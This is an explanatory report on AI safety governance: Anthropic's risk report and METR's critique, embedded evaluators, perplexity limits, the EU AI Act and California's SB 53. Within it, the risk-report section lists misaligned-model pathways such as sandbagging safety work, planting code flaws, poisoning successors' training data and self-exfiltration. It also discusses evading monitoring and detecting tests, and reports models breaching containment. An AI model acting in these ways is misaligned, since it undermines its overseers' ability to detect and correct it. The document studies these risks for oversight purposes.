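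The companies also cite competition. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, saying that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable" for one company and that the whole industry would have to deal with the larger risks together. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it had a clear lead over its competitors and could not make a strong case that it had contained the risk of catastrophe.

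OpenAI made a related change in April 2025, allowing itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and still keep stronger protections than the other developer. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the revised framework, though some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

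Critics reply that such clauses can weaken safeguards across the industry, because if each company measures its safeguards against its rivals', one company's retreat lets the others follow. They also doubt that a company is bound by a promise it can rewrite. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and considered frontier developers' voluntary commitments the weakest in design. His ratings are one person's judgment, but his test for accountability is reasonable. It requires an independent body that can see what a company does, demand reasons and impose consequences. The Seoul commitments gave no outside body the power to impose consequences. California's SB 53 has since made frameworks enforceable, although companies still write their own.

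The frameworks have some effect, since OpenAI made real sacrifices when it judged that Astra might have crossed a threshold. But the critics are right that a company under pressure can lower its own threshold, and that outsiders may not notice. A promise can be open to revision and still be binding if someone else has to approve the changes. In the version of Anthropic's framework that SaferAI graded, the board approved changes after consulting a separate trust, but both were part of the company's own governance. The 1977 Cambridge ordinance gave the power of approval to a city committee outside the laboratories.

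## Anthropic's risk report and METR's outside review

Under most safety frameworks, a company has to act once an evaluation shows that a model has a dangerous capability. This works badly for misalignment, because a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend might pass every test and misbehave later. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses how likely its models are to cause severe harm and gives its reasons. In August 2026, it argued in one of these reports that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was low. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the argument.

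### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic wrote its first report of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice. It rated the risk from the models deployed in summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". METR reviewed that report too. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) came out on August 14 and describes the situation as of July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the rating had risen from "very low" in February to "low". The report's argument concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and the slightly more capable Model 2, which Anthropic used only internally and had no plans to release.

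AI companies use their own models to write code and do research. Anthropic is concerned that a misaligned model could tamper with that work in ways that make a later disaster more likely, and it names eight ways this could happen. For example, a model might hold back effort on safety research, plant flaws in code for later models to exploit, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself onto outside computers.

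The argument then divides misalignment into three kinds. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic...*, reconstructs it claim by claim:

| Kind of misalignment | Why Anthropic expects little harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Models have misbehaved, but not in ways Anthropic considers catastrophic | Likely |
| Unknown, across a wide range of situations | It is very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
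| Unknown, in particular situations only | It is rarer, and current models could not get enough steps right to cause a catastrophe | Likely |

The report also claims that the eight pathways cover the important dangers and that nobody is likely to have deliberately misaligned a model. The LessWrong post calls the arguments for both claims unsatisfying, and says the first amounts to saying that the company thought of everything it could.

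Much of the case depends on a claim that Anthropic puts first, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately get around the methods it uses to check and control them. If models can't hide misbehavior, a search that finds no misbehavior is good evidence that it isn't happening.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, that investigators would notice a misaligned model 90% of the time, and that they never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 1%:

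(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90) ≈ 0.011

Now suppose the model hides so well that investigators would notice it only 20% of the time. The same clean result lowers the chance only to about 8%. The investigators saw the same thing in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how likely they assumed they were to notice the hiding.

Anthropic offers several kinds of evidence that severe, widespread misalignment is absent:

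- It trained earlier models in similar ways and saw nothing of the sort in them.
- When its researchers deliberately trained a model to be misaligned, the bad behavior was not subtle, so they would expect to notice it elsewhere. Anthropic became less sure of this after OpenAI's model breached Hugging Face.
- It considers it very unlikely that a model would misbehave in use without having shown similar behavior during training.
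- It tests each model's alignment, and believes that those tests still work if the model suspects it is being tested.

The argument about safeguards relies mostly on the expectation that a model trying to cause harm would need many attempts. Anthropic expects many of these attempts to happen where it is monitoring, and expects staff to catch at least one and respond. If monitoring catches each attempt with probability *q*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all go unnoticed is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Ten attempts would all go unnoticed about 3% of the time if *q* is 30%, and about 60% of the time if *q* is 5%. The true chances may be higher, because attempts that all exploit the same blind spot are not independent.

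Anthropic acknowledges many of the weaknesses. It says that its models might be better at hiding and might recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their capabilities might change suddenly as the models grow. It also says that deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute. The report includes a review by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

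Anthropic also disclosed facts that outsiders could not have found out. The most serious, according to The Next Web, is that for eleven months the company did not run its filters against helping with biological weapons on 133 million chats with contractors. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz highlights others, including a case in which unmonitored AI agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Such admissions help with the disclosure gap, but the measurement gap remains. They are also a good reason to be careful with claims that monitoring would catch a problem.

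### METR's verdict

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

This makes the conclusion less reassuring than it sounds. A company can apply good safeguards to its next model, but it cannot count on that model being equally limited, because it is spending a great deal of money to make it more capable.

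METR's reviewers were more critical of the report's argument than of its conclusion. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The second criticism goes further than the weaknesses Anthropic listed, because it is about whether the rating would have been different if the models had been more dangerous.

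METR had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from the public evidence. So a careful member of the public would have trusted the monitoring too much and could not have found the mistake. In the calculation above, the withheld examples were evidence that *q* was lower than it looked.

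Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's document and did not examine models or records themselves. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication. That is to Anthropic's credit, given how critical the review was. But as long as a company holds a veto, the public cannot know whether it has blocked other reviews.

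### Why a good test result may not carry over

METR's doubts about method apply beyond Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity about METR's work, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control.

One reason is that a test covers only a small sample of the situations in which a model will be used. By the rule of three, 10,000 trials without a failure are still compatible with up to about 300 failures per million uses, and that bound assumes the trials resemble actual use. A model might misbehave only in a combination of circumstances that no tester thought to try.

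Another reason is that models can sometimes detect a test, as Rost pointed out. Realistic tests help, but testers then need a way to know whether the model still detected the test. Developers also train models to behave well, and it is hard to tell from outside whether a model has learned to do so in general or only on the kind of question that appears in the tests.

Apollo Research, another organization that evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks come from a company's procedures and controls as much as from the model. A model with access to a company's code can do things that the same model cannot do in a chat window. Outside testers have usually received a finished model shortly before its release, when the company's staff may have already been using it for months. According to Apollo Research, testing the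 final version could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

Cotra concludes that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy what works, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could judge whether the investigators had done a good job. This requires a company to give the investigators access and let them publish.

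### Assessors inside the companies

An outside assessor is a person or organization, not employed by the developer, that examines the developer's models, records or claims. Until the autumn of 2026, outside assessors relied mostly on what companies gave them. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It took no payment, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

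On October 15 Anthropic announced a much closer arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the government examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The comparison is a little generous, since bank examiners have legal authority and METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it.

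Two publications of November 5 came from what METR calls a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the first, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could hardly have challenged the company's reading of its own threshold without this closer access to its internal data.

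The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows the drawback. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still disclose that redactions had happened and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to take METR's judgment on trust, which is what Cotra hoped to avoid.

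Anthropic gave a serious reason for the redactions. Detailed evidence about how a company automates its research is useful to rivals, and speeding them up could increase the risk being assessed. But for the same reason, companies are likely to redact the most important evidence most heavily.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organizations. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". What the company announced was narrower:

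| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice; six staff for four months | Two reports, including questions it could not answer |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of the monitoring may follow | Its own findings, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
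| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Within the agreed scope, METR sets its own priorities for the run it is studying. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. OpenAI can ask an assessor to delay a report or redact confidential information.

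Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

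Its most important restriction is that Transluce cannot publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will study at least one. Some of the worst risks arise before a model is released, so the public will not see findings about the models it has the most reason to worry about. The board committee will know the results, which is useful, but the committee is part of OpenAI.

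Talking to staff is another difficulty. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing something an employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so, and OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. These protections are sensible, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may well deter employees who have concerns about management.

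Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the program as meeting its pledge on outside auditors in the White House accord of September 2026.

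Payment seems to be less of a problem here than in audits that the audited company pays for, but an unpaid assessor still risks not being invited back. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work, by contrast, looks a lot like a contract to help OpenAI, which may make models safer without telling the public much about them.

### A limit on perplexity

If METR is right that the risk was low mainly because the models were limited, someone has to notice when the models become capable enough to raise it. On November 30 Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, a report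 by The Next Web, describes their suggested measure, perplexity, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every word or part of a word). To find its perplexity on a text, one takes the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next, multiplies them together, and adjusts for the length of the text:

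perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Suppose a text begins "She was tired, so she" and continues "went to bed early". One model gives these four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better model gives each word a probability of 1/2, so the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 2. If companies had agreed on a limit of 3, they could train the first model freely but would have to show adequate safeguards before building the second.

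The idea has some appeal because predicting text well takes knowledge of grammar, facts and how arguments go, so lower perplexity tends to accompany greater ability. The calculation takes little compute, and an assessor with access to the model can repeat it. It also doesn't require prior agreement on which tasks are dangerous. OpenAI had already published data on how its models' perplexity had changed over time, which Mowshowitz called "an excellent sign".

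Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but raised three objections.

The first is that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Two models may predict text equally well even though only one can do a week of programming work, because it has had more training on long tasks or has better tools.

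Kaplan also argued that the measure is easy to game. A company close to the limit would want its model to score worse, and might achieve this, for instance, with extra training that makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text but no worse at its job. Perplexity also depends on the text and on how a model splits it into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both to compare scores.

The third objection, perhaps the most worrying, is that a limit on perplexity would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety, and METR chose a reinforcement learning run when it searched for misbehavior at OpenAI. A limit could therefore lead companies to do more of the training that their assessors most want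 to examine.

Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, but the objections don't depend on that. They are strongest against using perplexity as the only limit. Perplexity could still be a useful trigger for closer examination, if outside assessors stepped in after a low score and companies still had to do other tests after a high one.

Training compute, the usual alternative, also has problems. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world at the time. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for a frontier model.

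## The European Union's code of practice and its late technical standards

The European Union also uses training compute to decide which AI models need the closest attention, but its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers of models above the threshold to assess and reduce severe risks. When legislators passed the act, there was no agreed way to measure most of those risks, and they left the methods to a code of practice and technical standards that experts would write later. The code appeared about three weeks before the developers' duties began, and the standards are more than a year late.

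### Duties first, methods later

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of weights and by the number of words or word pieces in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion word pieces, takes about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

This is just over the threshold above which the Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gives as examples models that make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and models that people lose control of. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable, which helps when smaller models catch up.

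The main duties of a developer of a model with systemic risk are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The evaluations must by law follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". No standardized protocol existed for most of these risks when the Act passed.

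The Act offers companies several ways to show that they comply. One is to follow a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks whether the finished standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and companies that follow it gain a "presumption of conformity". Regulators must treat those companies as compliant unless the regulators can show otherwise.

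Until such a standard exists, companies can rely on a code of practice, which gives them less protection. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the AI Office could still find a signatory in breach. A company can also satisfy the Commission without following the code.

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

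The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. The leaders of the safety and security chapter included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist known for warning about AI catastrophes, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs say the work took nine months and call the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Over 1,000 stakeholders took part, including AI developers, civil society groups and academics, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Act called for a finished code by May 2, 2025, but the drafters published it on July 10. The duties took effect on August 2.

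The code has three chapters. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, explains that the chapters on transparency and copyright are relevant to every developer of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. More than two dozen companies signed in the summer of 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

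The duties still apply to companies that refuse to sign. Meta has to evaluate its models, reduce their risks and report serious incidents, and xAI has to meet the rules on transparency and copyright. The Commission expects companies outside the code to explain how their own measures compare with it, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. These companies must first persuade the AI Office that their measures are adequate, whereas a signatory can point to those listed in the code.

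### From the first risk assessment to the incident report

The code builds on the safety frameworks that companies had already begun to write, but specifies much more of what they must contain. A signatory must describe the points during development at which it will run quick tests, the risk tiers it will use, and the safeguards each tier requires. It must also estimate when it expects to build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

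Before releasing a model, the company must carry out a full assessment:

1. It identifies the risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, including threats to public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each might happen.
2. It analyzes each risk. This involves gathering background information, running evaluations, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
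3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

A company worried that a model could break into hospital networks might give it practice networks to attack, ask security specialists to work with it, and measure how much faster they succeed. Testers must try to bring out the model's full ability and guard against deliberate underperformance. Unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, the company must also bring in qualified outside assessors or show that it searched for some and found none. What makes an assessor qualified and independent is still unsettled, so the AI Office held a workshop on the question. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* covers that workshop.

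The company then compares the results with its tiers. For example, it might have decided in advance that a model that can take over a moderately well-defended hospital network is too dangerous to release without strict controls on who uses it. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies choose for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must define measurable tiers beforehand so that they cannot relax them just before a release. Under the wording reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a signatory must use this comparison to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using a model.

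A company must send the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report before the model reaches the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The code allows a short delay in some cases if the company sends an interim version. The company has to publish only a summary, and only as far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out sensitive commercial details.

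After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. If it learns that the model was involved in a serious incident, its first report is due within these limits:

| What happened | Time to report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

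Signatories must also review their frameworks at least every 12 months while a model is on the market, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable. With every update they must supply a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. This directly addresses the unannounced revisions that Zhu found, although signatories must explain the changes to the AI Office and not necessarily to the public. A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stricter promise, as seems to have happened with Microsoft's six-monthly reviews.

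### "State of the art" in place of a fixed test

The code repeatedly requires companies to use the state of the art, meaning the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond ordinary best practice. It never specifies a test that a model must pass. Samwald and colleagues write that companies will often need to adopt at least the state of the art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. They also invoke the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess completely from scientific data.

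A test named in the code would have gone out of date quickly. If the drafters had listed specific hacking exercises in 2025, the leading models of 2026 would probably have solved them all, and a company could have kept running them without learning anything. The code instead requires companies to use state-of-the-art methods, so the requirement becomes stricter as methods improve, without any amendment to the text.

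The drawback is that a company and a regulator may disagree about what the state of the art is. One developer might rely on automated hacking exercises and another on trials with human testers, and each could find experts to defend its choice. In August 2025, METR (2025) released a model safety framework, based mainly on the code, that any company may copy. METR's November revision lists qualities that an evaluation should have, including internal validity (the test measures what it is supposed to measure), external validity (the result holds outside the test), reproducibility and a margin for error. Such criteria help a regulator show that a company ran a test badly, but they are much less help in deciding what result is good enough.

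The state of the art may also be inadequate. SaferAI rated Anthropic's framework highest, yet METR doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. A company could therefore use the best methods available, satisfy the code, and still not know how dangerous its model is. The code only partly addresses this problem, by requiring safety margins and outside evaluation.

### Why the standards are late

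The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) explains that the standards European bodies are now writing concern "high-risk" AI systems. For these systems, the Act regulates particular uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan. Developers of such software need standards for matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and they have no code of practice to follow until those standards are ready.

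In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, to write the standards. Euronews (2025) reported that the standards, due by August 2025, had slipped to 2026. The Commission's Joint Research Centre had warned in 2024 that work was slower than expected and that agreeing on what to write was difficult. Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, blames the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources and a timetable that was tight from the start for the delay. The responsible committee was one of Europe's largest and most diverse, so consensus took time.

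Some of the Act's requirements also had no precedent in existing international standards. ISO's general approach to risk management, for instance, mostly covers risks to an organization's own objectives, while the Act covers harm to other people's health, safety and rights. A bank can manage its own risks well even if its lending software discriminates against customers.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional package of measures". One measure let the two bodies publish a standard straight after a successful public enquiry, without the usual final vote. This saved months but gave dissenting experts one less chance to object. By then, Smith writes, arguments over working methods, participation and governance had divided the hundreds of experts involved.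 The delay resembles the one over nanomaterial test methods, except that the writers of AI standards faced an approaching legal deadline.

### The Digital Omnibus and the current timetable

Duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. As it became clear that the standards would not be ready, the Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, to amend the Act as part of a wider package called the Digital Omnibus, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches* describes the original proposal, which tied the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support but set final dates after which the duties would apply anyway.

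Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, replaced this link with fixed dates. According to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, these are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The Council gave its final approval on June 29, 2026, and the amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline.

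Fixed dates were better than a date that depended on the standards. Many of the companies that must obey the high-risk rules also send experts to the standards committee. If the duties had begun only once the standards were ready, some of those companies would have had a reason to keep arguing. The delay still leaves job applicants and borrowers without the Act's protections for another 16 months.

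The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it actually expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent |
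| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into products, such as medical devices |

Developers of general-purpose models had a code to follow when their duties began, so the lack of harmonised standards did not delay enforcement. Makers of high-risk systems had no substitute for the standards, so legislators postponed their deadline.

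### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, access and evaluate models, and order companies to reduce risks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

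The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in Europe. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside assessors, and how they monitored use after release. More than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine.

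The incidents in which AI models broke out of tests were a harder case. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that it filed no report about RubyGems, an online software registry that its agents had used in May. Independent security researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. Whether OpenAI broke the rule depends partly on which account is right and partly on how serious an incident must be to require a report, which the Act does not make entirely clear. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

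In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organizations' systems. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed. A panel of independent scientists contributed questions.

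The companies may have a legal defense. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it covers models that escape from a test. The Commission told Soares, for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026), that the duties last from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied that the Act is product legislation, built around putting products on the market. The exemption does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", but legislators seem to have had planned trials in mind rather than accidents.

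The code helps the Commission somewhat here, because by signing it, OpenAI and Anthropic recognized that they should manage risks throughout development, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Commission's legal powers. This gap matters most for models that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, because a market recall would not affect them.

Staffing also limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR placed six people at Anthropic alone. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office had the powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and expertise.

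### Binding duties with provisional methods

The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence so far for imposing duties early. When the companies' voluntary answers fell short, the AI Office could require better ones without waiting for a new law. Defra and the EPA could not do this under their voluntary nanomaterials schemes. The AI Office also does not need an agreed measure of catastrophic risk to ask how often models have escaped.

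Vagueness is a more serious problem when the AI Office wants to punish a company, because it would be hard to prove in court that an evaluation fell below the state of the art, or that a risk was unacceptable when the company itself had chosen the acceptable level. It would be much easier to fine a developer for ignoring a request or hiding a death, so the Office will probably have the most success enforcing duties to report and explain until evaluation methods improve. It could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of evaluations it considers inadequate.

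The complaint about cost is stronger for small companies than for developers of the largest models. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in applying the Act, though Mistral signed the code a few weeks later. A small maker of hiring software could reasonably object to building a compliance system before the standards it would have to meet were published. A developer that can pay for a training run of 10²⁵ operations has less reason to object, and the code allows simplified compliance for smaller companies.

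Critics also worry that the companies influenced their own rules. In March 2025 the third draft of the code made it optional to assess risks such as large-scale discrimination, and several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested. The final text partly reversed this by requiring companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, but the four named dangers are the only ones they must always assess. The standards process has drawn similar complaints. In a case before the European Ombudsman, which investigates EU institutions, a complainant had questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on the AI committee.

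Some influence from developers was unavoidable because they had most of the experience of testing frontier models, which the drafters needed. That influence continues after the drafting because the companies' own research strongly affects what counts as the state of the art. Independent chairs could limit the companies' influence over the text, but checking the companies' methods requires people who can run the evaluations themselves. The Act gives the AI Office the power to run them, but it is doubtful that 36 people can do so for every leading developer.

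## California's SB 53 and the first disputes under it

Most leading American AI companies are based in California, whose frontier AI law is much less detailed than the EU's code of practice. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state can therefore enforce promises that the company chose for itself. During the law's first year, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking such promises. The state's attorney general then sued the company after an incident that, according to the state, SB 53 had not required it to report.

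### From SB 1047 to a disclosure law

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 53 and the bill that preceded it, SB 1047. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to shut a model down, undergo a yearly independent audit, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

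OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), eight of California's representatives in Congress also intervened, an unusual step for a state bill. Some opponents argued that the science of AI testing was too young to support the bill's duties, because a developer could hardly know what reasonable care required if nobody could measure the risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

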